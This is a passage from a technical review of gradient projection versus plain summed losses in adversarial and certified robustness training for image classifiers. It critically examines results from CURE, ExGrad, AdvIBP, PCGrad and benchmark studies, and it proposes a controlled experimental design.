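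4. Update the weights with the chosen mixture.

A larger R allows coefficients further from an equal mix. At R = 0.8, the clean coefficient was negative for 58.4% of batches in the first epoch, and soon for nearly all batches. The table gives accuracy in percent for a WideResNet-28-4 on CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs. The last column shows how much of the clean gradient's direction remains in the whole update late in training. A value of 1 means as much as in the clean gradient.

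| Method | Unperturbed images | PGD | AutoAttack | Remaining clean component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWP alone | 82.62 | 56.48 | 51.07 | not reported |
| ExGrad, R = 0.8 | 83.75 | 56.51 | 51.25 | 0.73 |
| ExGrad, R = 1.0 | 81.19 | 58.95 | 50.71 | 0.27 |
| ExGrad, R = 1.2 | 79.77 | 59.23 | 49.96 | 0.15 |

Stronger subtraction improved accuracy under PGD but reduced it under AutoAttack. At R = 0.8, the AutoAttack gain over AWP is within the variation between runs. The evidence is stronger on CIFAR-100, where the same setting raised AutoAttack accuracy from 25.78% to 27.53% and clean accuracy from 53.96% to 57.80%. All these figures may be slightly high because Ye and colleagues used PGD accuracy on the test images to choose when to stop each run.

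To test whether the negative sign matters, they fixed the clean coefficient at 0.1, 0, −0.1 and −0.2 in turn and let the other two adapt. PGD accuracy rose from 55.53% to 56.44%, 57.12% and 57.40%, while clean accuracy fell from 84.91% to 81.17%. They report no AutoAttack figures for this test. Because PGD and AutoAttack accuracy diverge in the main results, the rise under PGD may not mean greater robustness.

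Ye and colleagues also checked whether longer steps explained their gains, a control that the tests of GP and CA-AT lack. They rescaled every update to the length of the AWP gradient. At R = 1.0, PGD accuracy was still 58.65%, so most of the gain over AWP came from the direction of the updates.

### Whether GP and ExGrad contradict each other

An update with a negative clean coefficient can still improve clean accuracy, because the adversarial gradient usually has a component in the clean direction and the subtraction may remove only part of it. Suppose the clean gradient is (1, 0) and the adversarial gradient is (1, 1). Coefficients of −0.2 and 1.2 then give (1, 1.2), which still lowers the clean loss. Late in ExGrad's training on CIFAR-10, the whole update pointed against the clean gradient in none of the batches at R = 0.8 and in 22% of them at R = 1.2.

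The two methods still turn the update in opposite directions. The adversarial gradient is 45 degrees from the clean direction, and ExGrad's mixture is 50 degrees. If the two gradients in this example were the epoch-long changes that GP combines, GP would produce (0.85, 0.5), which is 30 degrees from the clean direction.

Both sets of results can still be correct. GP's gain in robustness may come from taking shorter steps, in which case it doesn't show that natural updates help. How much the clean gradient helps may also depend on what it is combined with, and ExGrad always has AWP available. Without AWP, its combination of clean and adversarial gradients reached only 53.37% under PGD. The methods also work on different timescales, since ExGrad chooses coefficients that improve the current batch's margins, while GP adds the accumulated result of a whole natural epoch in selected layers. A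 direct test would add, omit or subtract the natural part in otherwise identical training runs with matched step lengths, and compare the resulting networks under AutoAttack.

### The case for a plain sum of losses

Research on multi-task learning raises a broader doubt about whether projection is worth its cost. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, compared PCGrad, MGDA and several other rules with unitary scalarization, which simply minimises the sum of the losses. They gave every method access to standard regularization, such as dropout, a penalty on squared weights, and early stopping. The comparison covered five benchmarks:

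| Benchmark | Tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-MNIST | Two digit-recognition tasks | No clear winner over ten runs |
| CelebA | 40 attributes of faces | No method consistently better than the sum; PCGrad about 35 times slower |
| Cityscapes | Segmentation and depth in street scenes | No clear winner; PCGrad about 30% slower |
| Meta-World MT10 | Ten robot-control tasks | The sum on a par with the other methods |
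| Meta-World MT50 | 50 robot-control tasks | PCGrad slightly ahead on average, but not significantly |

Earlier studies had found PCGrad clearly better on the robot tasks. Kurin and colleagues attribute much of the difference to how those studies stabilised training, including how they scaled the rewards. On MT50, a run took about 15 hours with the plain sum and more than a week with PCGrad. The gap would be much smaller for two norms, since most of PCGrad's extra time goes into computing a separate gradient for each task.

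They propose that the specialised rules work partly as regularizers. When they removed all explicit regularization on CelebA, training with the plain sum soon brought the training losses close to their minimum and then overfitted. The other rules overfitted later, much as the plain sum did with a penalty on the weights. With early stopping, the plain sum matched them. Conflicting gradients had not prevented the network from fitting the training data, and the difficulty here was generalizing to new images.

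PCGrad could have this effect because it can stop before the summed loss reaches its minimum, which can reduce overfitting. Its random projection order also adds noise when there are three or more losses, but not when there are only two, as with a pair of norms.

Another rule, GradDrop, provides a more direct test of the role of conflict. It randomly removes gradient entries whose signs disagree between tasks. On CelebA, Kurin and colleagues closely matched its results by removing entries at random, regardless of sign.

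### Where the dispute over scalarization stands

In a review published at about the same time, Xin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in a different way. According to Kurin and colleagues, they argue that a sum with tuned weights can match the specialised rules in both training and generalization. Kurin and colleagues present regularization as only a partial explanation. They acknowledge that the plain sum may do worse in other settings, and that some of the rules might benefit from more tuning than their computing budget permitted.

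Researchers have kept proposing projection rules since then. Xue and colleagues argued in 2025 that no weighted average of the clean and adversarial losses gives a near-optimal trade-off, but their evidence relies on weak attacks. In 2026, Menon and colleagues responded to PCGrad's poor results on some physics problems by normalizing the gradients rather than returning to a plain sum.

The updates ExGrad selects include negative weights, which ordinary scalarization excludes. But a good fixed mixture gave most of the benefit, at least under PGD attack. When Ye and colleagues fixed the three coefficients at −0.326, 0.601 and 0.725 for a whole run, PGD accuracy reached 58.35%, about three-quarters of the way from AWP to the adaptive version. They had to run the adaptive method first to find these coefficients.

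Minimising a fixed weighted sum of the losses can miss a balanced solution. Suppose training could produce three networks, whose l-infinity and l2 losses are (1, 3), (3, 1) and (2.1, 2.1). The third is the most balanced, but no non-negative weights give it the lowest weighted sum. Minimising the larger of the two losses would select it. PCGrad is not guaranteed to find it, so this limitation is a better argument for a method like MAX than for projection.

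### What carries over to conflict between norms

The results for GP, CA-AT and ExGrad concern conflict between clean and robust training, which differs from conflict between norms. An unperturbed image lies inside its own perturbation ball, so its loss cannot exceed the worst-case loss in that ball, and a network with a low worst-case loss also has a low clean loss. At the radii CURE uses, neither the l-infinity ball nor the l2 ball contains the other, so a low worst-case loss in one does not guarantee a low worst-case loss in the other. A rule that combines clean and robust updates well could therefore still fail on two incompatible norms.

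Using GP between two norms would require choosing one as the goal, and GP would discard the other norm's update wherever the two conflict. PCGrad suits this case better because it treats both losses the same way, but none of these adversarial-training studies applied it between norms.

The multi-task results are closer in form because they involve several equally important losses. However, multi-task benchmarks usually score each task separately or average the scores, while union accuracy counts an image only if the network is robust on it in every norm. The regularization explanation also depends on the network being able to fit its training data. Tramèr and Boneh's adversarially trained network could do this, but a network given certified training at large radii is less likely to, because the bounds already restrict it so heavily that it misclassifies many unperturbed images. Extra regularization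 would probably not help such a network, but a rule that made the losses easier to minimise might.

The problem with CA-AT's evaluation does not apply to certification by a sound verifier. Gradient masking can make a network appear robust by causing an attack to miss damaging perturbations, but a sound verifier will not certify an image that has one.

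## Whether projection helps certified training

Jiang and colleagues isolated the effect of GP on certified accuracy in one experiment. On CIFAR-10, with an l-infinity radius of 8/255, they trained one network with the CURE-Max loss and bound alignment, and another with GP added. The table gives percentages, with certified accuracy in the last four columns.

| Training | Accuracy on unperturbed images | l-infinity | l2 | l1 | Union |
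|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bound alignment | 50.2 | 33.8 | 25.4 | 27.9 | 23.6 |
| Bound alignment and GP | 49.5 | 34.2 | 28.1 | 32.0 | 26.3 |

Gradient projection (GP) raised union certified accuracy by 2.7 points and lowered clean accuracy by 0.7. Both networks had their lowest certified accuracy in l2. The whole union gain came from l2, because the share of images that passed in l2 but failed in another norm was 1.8% with and without GP. Certified l-infinity accuracy also rose slightly, so the l2 gain did not reduce l-infinity robustness.

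The fall in clean accuracy is surprising because GP mixes in updates from training on unperturbed images. If those updates taught the network useful features, clean accuracy should probably have risen too, as it did by 0.3 points in *RAMP*'s single-norm test. GP also shortens the steps, which could make a network easier to certify without making it more accurate. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because it has no run that halves the certified steps without mixing in the clean-training updates. It also has no run with GP but without bound alignment, which would show whether GP helps by itself.

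Jiang and colleagues also varied β, the weight on the natural part, and found CURE-Scratch "generally insensitive" to it. At β = 0.25, each layer's update is three quarters of its certified change plus a quarter of the natural change that GP keeps. At β = 0.75, the fractions are swapped. If accuracy is about the same at both settings, neither the length of the certified step nor the amount of natural training affects it much over that range.

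Accuracy that barely changes with β is hard to reconcile with a real gain from natural training, because setting β to 0 switches GP off and should return accuracy to about 23.6%. Either accuracy rises quickly at small values of β and then levels off, or the differences that Jiang and colleagues regard as insensitivity are nearly as large as the 2.7-point gain. Repeated runs at β = 0 and at a few small values would distinguish these two explanations.

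### Where the headline gains come from

In the abstract of the published version, Jiang and colleagues write that CURE improves union robustness "to" 32.0% on MNIST, and they give 25.8% for CIFAR-10 and 10.6% for TinyImageNet in the same way. These figures are gains over l-infinity training, in percentage points, and not the levels reached. They also come from three different methods, only one of which uses GP:

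| Data | Method | Union, l-infinity training (%) | Union, this method (%) | Gain (points) | Uses GP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | CURE-Scratch | 38.5 | 70.5 | 32.0 | Yes |
| CIFAR-10 | CURE-Finetune | 3.5 | 29.3 | 25.8 | No |
| TinyImageNet | CURE-Random | 12.9 | 23.5 | 10.6 | No |

CURE-Finetune starts from a network that has already had certified training for l-infinity and trains it further with the CURE-Max loss and bound alignment, for a fifth as many epochs as CURE-Scratch. Jiang and colleagues do not mention GP when they describe CURE-Finetune, and their timings are consistent with leaving it out, since an epoch on MNIST takes 148 seconds, the same as for CURE-Scratch without GP.

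On CIFAR-10, CURE-Finetune's union accuracy is 3.0 points higher than CURE-Scratch's, but its clean accuracy is 40.2%, compared with 49.5% for CURE-Scratch. CURE-Scratch gains 22.8 points over l-infinity training, and in the ablation, GP accounts for 2.7 of them.

The MNIST gain could owe more to GP, but there is no ablation to show it. CURE-Finetune reached 63.2%, which accounts for 24.7 points of the 32.0-point gain. The other 7.3 points could come from GP or other differences between fine-tuning and training from scratch. Most of the improvement was in l1, the weakest norm on this data set and one that CURE doesn't train on. Certified l1 accuracy rose from 38.9% with l-infinity training to 71.5% with CURE-Scratch.

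The abstract's two other CIFAR-10 figures also come from methods without GP. CURE-Joint gained 6.8 points against geometric changes such as rotation and scaling, and CURE-Random gained 16.0 points against attacks that alter a 2×2-pixel patch. CURE-Scratch gained 4.8 and 10.1 points in the same tests.

Comparing CURE-Scratch with the best of the three simpler methods gives a better idea of the combined effect of bound alignment and GP. The table gives union certified accuracy in percent.

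| Data and l-infinity radius | l-infinity only | Best of Joint, Max and Random | CURE-Finetune | CURE-Scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 94.9 | 97.2 | 96.5 | 97.5 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 38.5 | 50.3 | 63.2 | 70.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 60.3 | 60.0 | 59.7 | 61.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 3.5 | 24.0 | 29.3 | 26.3 |
| CIFAR-100, 2/255 | 14.8 | 27.0 | not reported | 30.4 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 12.9 | 23.5 | 16.6 | 22.4 |

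CURE-Scratch beats the best simpler method in five of the six settings, but the margin exceeds four points only on MNIST at the larger radii. Its clean accuracy equals that method's in one setting and is 0.7 to 3.5 points lower in the other five. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CURE-Scratch is the only CURE method with higher union accuracy than plain l-infinity training, gaining 0.9 points but losing 3.2 points of clean accuracy.

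### How certain the gain from GP is

Jiang and colleagues verified 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, so the gain of 2.7 points is a net gain of 27 images. Both networks were tested on the same images, which allows a paired test using only the images whose verdict changed. If GP made no difference, each changed image would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss, and the net gain from n changed images would have a standard deviation of √n. A net gain of 27 would then be significant at the 5% level if it exceeded 1.96 × √n, which requires fewer than about 190 changed images.

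For example, if 111 images changed, with 69 gains and 42 losses, a difference this large would arise by chance about 1% of the time. If 251 changed, with 139 gains and 112 losses, it would arise by chance about 9% of the time. The published totals do not include how many images changed.

*CTBENCH* gives a rough idea of that number. Mao and colleagues counted how many of six networks, each trained with a different certified training method, were certified on each CIFAR-10 test image at l-infinity radius 8/255. Their counts imply that two of these networks get different verdicts on about 11% of images on average. If CURE's two networks differ about as much, roughly 110 of the 1,000 verdicts changed, and the gain passes the test.

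However, the paired test compares two particular networks, and retraining with a different random seed gives different ones. Jiang and colleagues report one run per method. Mao and colleagues ran each method three times, and the standard deviation of certified accuracy at 8/255 between runs was 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points. It was largest for SABR, the method CURE builds on.

If CURE's union accuracy varies from run to run as much as SABR's l-infinity accuracy, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.9 points. The choice of 1,000 images adds an uncertainty of about 1.05 points if 11% of verdicts changed. The combined standard error is about 1.4 points, so the gain from GP is almost exactly two standard errors. This evidence is borderline, and would be weaker if union accuracy varies more than l-infinity accuracy, which is plausible because the balance between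 the norms can also shift between runs.

The TinyImageNet results come from only 170 images. CURE-Random was certified on 40 of them, CURE-Scratch on 38 and the l-infinity network on 22. The two-image difference between CURE-Random and CURE-Scratch is too small to be significant in any paired test. CURE-Random's 18-image lead over the l-infinity network is more reliable. Their certification results can differ on at most 62 images, so the lead is significant in a paired test however the certified images overlap.

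On CIFAR-100, every published certified accuracy is a multiple of 0.2%, which suggests that Jiang and colleagues verified 500 images. CURE-Scratch's lead over CURE-Random would then be 17 images.

### Projection between an adversarial and a certified loss

Before CURE, certified training had used a form of gradient projection to combine two losses for the same norm. In *Adversarial Training and Provable Robustness*, Fan and Li (2020) proposed AdvIBP, which trains on two losses for l-infinity: an adversarial loss from a one-step attack with a random start, and an IBP loss. The adversarial loss is a lower bound on the worst-case loss and the IBP loss is an upper bound. Fan and Li argue that lowering both is therefore more likely to give a network that is both robust in practice and provably robust.

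The rule depends on the inner product of the two gradients:

- If it is positive, AdvIBP moves along the line that bisects the angle between them. The length of the step is the average of the two gradients' components along that line.
- If it is zero or negative, AdvIBP gives priority to one of the gradients, removes its component along the other, and discards the rest of the other gradient.

When the two gradients don't conflict, bisecting the angle between them keeps the longer one from dominating the direction of the update. Suppose the adversarial gradient is (10, 0) and the IBP gradient is (0.6, 0.8). Their sum, (10.6, 0.8), is only 4 degrees from the adversarial gradient. AdvIBP uses (4.4, 2.2), which is about 27 degrees from each.

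When the adversarial and IBP gradients conflict, the rule uses only one of the two projected gradients that PCGrad adds together. For example, if the adversarial gradient is (3, 1) and the IBP gradient is (−2, 1), giving priority to the IBP loss produces (−0.5, 1.5). A descent step with this gradient and a step size of 0.01 lowers the IBP loss by 0.025 and leaves the adversarial loss unchanged. PCGrad would also add the projected adversarial gradient, (1, 2), and lower both losses.

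AdvIBP decides which gradient takes priority by estimating how much further the attack could have raised the loss. If the estimate is below a threshold, the attack counts as strong enough and the adversarial gradient takes priority. Otherwise, the IBP gradient does. The threshold falls steadily during training, so the adversarial loss mostly has priority early on, when the IBP bounds are very loose, and the IBP loss mostly has priority later.

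Two details keep AdvIBP from fully removing a conflict. The first is how it computes the weights. Fan and Li use moving averages over earlier batches, because if they used the current batch, the same noise would affect both a gradient and its weight, which would bias the update. But their formula divides by the square of the average length of the batch gradients, and noise makes batch gradients longer than the full gradient.

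Suppose both full gradients have length 1, the cosine between them is −0.5, and the batch noise is three times as long as either gradient. Removing the conflict from one gradient would require adding 0.5 times the other. If the moving averages have smoothed out the noise, the formula adds only 0.05 times it, so about 90% of the conflict remains.

The second detail is that AdvIBP adds a penalty, half the square of the IBP loss, when the IBP gradient has priority. The penalty's gradient is the IBP gradient multiplied by the IBP loss, and AdvIBP does not project it. In the example above, with an IBP loss of 1, the update becomes (−2.5, 2.5). A step of 0.01 then lowers the IBP loss by 0.075 but raises the adversarial loss by 0.05.

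### What Fan and Li prove and measure

Fan and Li prove one theorem for gradients that agree and one for gradients that conflict. The first assumes that the gradients' inner product is positive. It bounds the squared gradient of the true worst-case loss, averaged over T steps, by a term that shrinks as 1/√T plus a constant. The constant depends on how far the attack falls short of the worst case, and is zero for a perfect attack.

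The theorem for conflicting gradients concerns the IBP loss when the attack is weak. Fan and Li interpret it as showing that training approaches a point where that loss has zero gradient. As printed, the theorem does not show this. Its upper limit is proportional to

(1/√T) × [1 + sum over all T steps of (1 + average IBP loss)²]

Each term of the sum is at least 1, so the sum is at least T and the bound grows at least as fast as √T. Dividing the sum by T would fix the rate, but the published statement does not do this. Fan and Li acknowledge that the IBP loss itself may not converge.

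Fan and Li compared projection directly with scalarization, using a baseline with the same warm-up that minimised the plain sum of the two losses. AdvIBP reduced the verified error by 9.1% to 31.9% relative to this baseline. This is stronger evidence for projection than anything in CURE, because the baseline uses the same two losses. But Fan and Li tried only equal weights, and they tested the whole rule, including the bisecting step and the changing priority, rather than projection alone.

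The next table compares the error rates, in percent, of AdvIBP and CROWN-IBP for the largest network. CROWN-IBP uses tighter linear bounds in part of training.

| Data and l-infinity radius | AdvIBP: clean | AdvIBP: verified | CROWN-IBP: clean | CROWN-IBP: verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 40.61 | 51.66 | 28.48 | 46.03 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 52.86 | 66.57 | 54.02 | 66.94 |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 64.40 | 76.05 | 66.06 | 76.80 |
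| MNIST, 0.3 | 1.58 | 8.23 | 1.62 | 6.68 |

AdvIBP is slightly ahead at the two larger CIFAR-10 radii but has higher verified error in the other two rows. The abstract's 6.60% figure for MNIST is for a variant, AdvCROWN-IBP, which uses CROWN-IBP's bounds during the warm-up.

### Fixed weights in later work

Later methods have done better with fixed weighted sums. MTL-IBP (De Palma and colleagues, 2024) minimises (1 − α) times an adversarial loss plus α times the IBP loss, the same two kinds of loss as in AdvIBP. AD-CERT (Melis and colleagues, 2026) replaces the adversarial loss with a distillation loss, which trains the network to give the same class probabilities on an attacked image as an adversarially trained "teacher" network gives on the original. Melis and colleagues describe the resulting objective as a scalarization.

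The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in percent. The IBP and MTL-IBP figures come from *CTBENCH*.

| Method | Clean, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvIBP | 59.4 | 48.3 | 47.1 | 33.4 |
| IBP | 67.5 | 56.0 | 48.5 | 35.3 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.8 | 64.4 | 54.3 | 35.4 |
| AD-CERT | 79.2 | 65.1 | 53.7 | 35.8 |

In *CTBENCH*, the best α tried for MTL-IBP at radius 8/255 was 0.5, which weights the adversarial and IBP losses equally, as in Fan and Li's baseline. At 2/255, the best α was 0.01, which gives the adversarial loss 99 times the weight of the IBP loss, so an equal-weight baseline would be a poor test of scalarization at that radius.

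The later methods also use a different network, better initialization and a stronger verifier, so the table does not show that projection is harmful. At 2/255, for example, a branch-and-bound verifier certifies MTL-IBP's network on 64.41% of images, while IBP alone certifies it on only 0.62%. Fan and Li verified their networks with IBP alone, so the fairest comparison at this radius is with plain IBP training. IBP certifies that network on 54.2% of images, still about six points more than AdvIBP's. None of these later results includes a version with projection.

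Changing the network can matter more than changing how the losses combine. In Melis and colleagues' comparison, the highest certified accuracy at 8/255 is 40.39%, achieved by SortNet, a network whose design limits how fast its outputs can change with its inputs.

### How tuning changes the rankings

The gain from GP is small enough that differences in tuning could produce or hide it. Mao and colleagues found that one setting, the penalty on absolute weights, changed the certified accuracy of IBP training by 1.9 points at 2/255 and 0.9 points at 8/255. On MNIST at radius 0.3, the best earlier method led IBP by 0.52 points in the original publications, but the lead shrank to 0.15 points after Mao and colleagues tuned every method.

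The order of the methods can also reverse. Mao and colleagues trained a smaller network with their own code and with De Palma and colleagues' code, using settings tuned for a larger network in both cases. Certified accuracy is in percent:

| Method | De Palma and colleagues' code | *CTBENCH* code |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 81.81 | 92.88 |
| SABR | 90.87 | 92.62 |
| MTL-IBP | 91.45 | 92.49 |

IBP ranks last by about nine points with one program and first with the other. Melis and colleagues found a similar sensitivity when they retrained CC-DIST, a rival distillation method, with their own teacher and with settings chosen for AD-CERT. Its certified accuracy at 2/255 was 59.80%, compared with 64.60% in the original publication, a drop larger than the gain from GP.

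The ranking can also depend on how much clean accuracy a user will give up. Kaulen and colleagues tuned four methods with 300 trials each and kept each method's Pareto front, the configurations that no other configuration beat on both clean and certified accuracy. At 8/255, IBP and CROWN-IBP did best at high clean accuracy, while SABR and MTL-IBP did best at high certified accuracy. At 2/255, tuning raised SABR's clean and certified accuracy by more than a point each over earlier results.

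At 2/255, Jiang and colleagues' l-infinity baseline, SABR, had 60.3% certified accuracy, and CURE-Scratch had 61.2%. Mao and colleagues' version of SABR reached 63.6% on the full test set. Since union accuracy nearly equals l-infinity accuracy in Jiang and colleagues' networks at these radii, a better-tuned SABR network might match or beat CURE-Scratch on the union without any training for l2. The comparison is imperfect because the two studies verified different numbers of images and Mao and colleagues did not test l2 or l1.

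At 8/255, Jiang and colleagues added GP to a method that had lower clean accuracy (50.2% against 53.0%) and lower union accuracy (23.6% against 24.0%) than CURE-Random. GP raised the method's union accuracy to 26.3% but lowered its clean accuracy to 49.5%. The result is not a clear improvement on CURE-Random, because its union accuracy is higher but its clean accuracy is lower.

Natural training can also be combined with certified training without projection, by adding the clean loss as a weighted term. Mao and colleagues tested this for single-norm training and found that some weight on the clean loss could considerably improve both clean and certified accuracy at small radii. For SABR at 2/255, the best weight was 0.3. At 8/255, the radius of the GP ablation, the best weight was zero for every method. Kaulen and colleagues, however, found that IBP benefited from more weight on the clean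 loss at both radii. GP therefore needs to be compared with a weighted sum in which the clean-loss weight is tuned.

### A fair test

A fair test would have to separate GP's ingredients and also try projection between the norms themselves. Six training rules would be enough:

| Rule | Purpose |
|---|---|
| A. Certified training for l-infinity and l2 | Baseline |
| B. Rule A, keeping half of each epoch's change | Effect of shorter steps |
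| C. Rule A plus a clean loss with a tuned weight | Effect of natural training without projection |
| D. Rule A with GP | Effect of GP |
| E. Weighted sum of the l-infinity and l2 losses, with a tuned weight | Baseline for PCGrad |
| F. PCGrad on the same two losses | Effect of projection between norms |

If D does no better than B, the natural updates don't help. If D beats B but not C, natural training helps but the projection is unnecessary. Rule A should be run both as CURE-Max with bound alignment and as CURE-Random, since GP may not help both.

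For F, the researchers would record the cosine between the two norms' gradients in each layer, before and after Adam rescales them. If the cosine is rarely negative, PCGrad will seldom change the gradients, and a result equal to E's would provide little evidence of how well projection handles conflict.

Every rule should get the same number of tuning trials, scored on images held back from the training set. The final comparison should use new random seeds. With five runs per rule and a standard deviation of 0.6 points between runs, the standard error of a difference would be about 0.4 points. Even if the standard deviation were 1.5 points, a true gain of 2.7 points would be almost three standard errors. Verifying all 10,000 test images would reduce the uncertainty from the choice of images from about 1.05 points to 0.33.

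The results should cover the full range of trade-offs between clean accuracy and union certified accuracy. Varying the size of the l-infinity box would cover much of that range, because Kaulen and colleagues found this setting highly effective at trading one accuracy for the other in SABR. GP would be an improvement if its curve lay above the others, but if its points fell on the same curve, it would only be another way to trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy.

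Each of these studies ran only part of this test. Jiang and colleagues compared A with D once, and Fan and Li compared projection with an untuned sum for a single norm. Mao and colleagues tuned methods evenly but only for l-infinity, as did Kaulen and colleagues.

Compute time is one obstacle. A 180-epoch CURE run on CIFAR-10 takes about 20 hours on an A40, so five runs of all six rules would take about 600 hours. Tuning each rule with 300 full-length trials, as Kaulen and colleagues did for each method, would add about 36,000 hours. A shorter time limit per image could reduce the time needed for verification. When Kaulen and colleagues cut the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds, their CIFAR-10 fronts did not change and the total verification time for SABR at 2/255 fell from 1,585 to 227 hours, though they tested only l-infinity.
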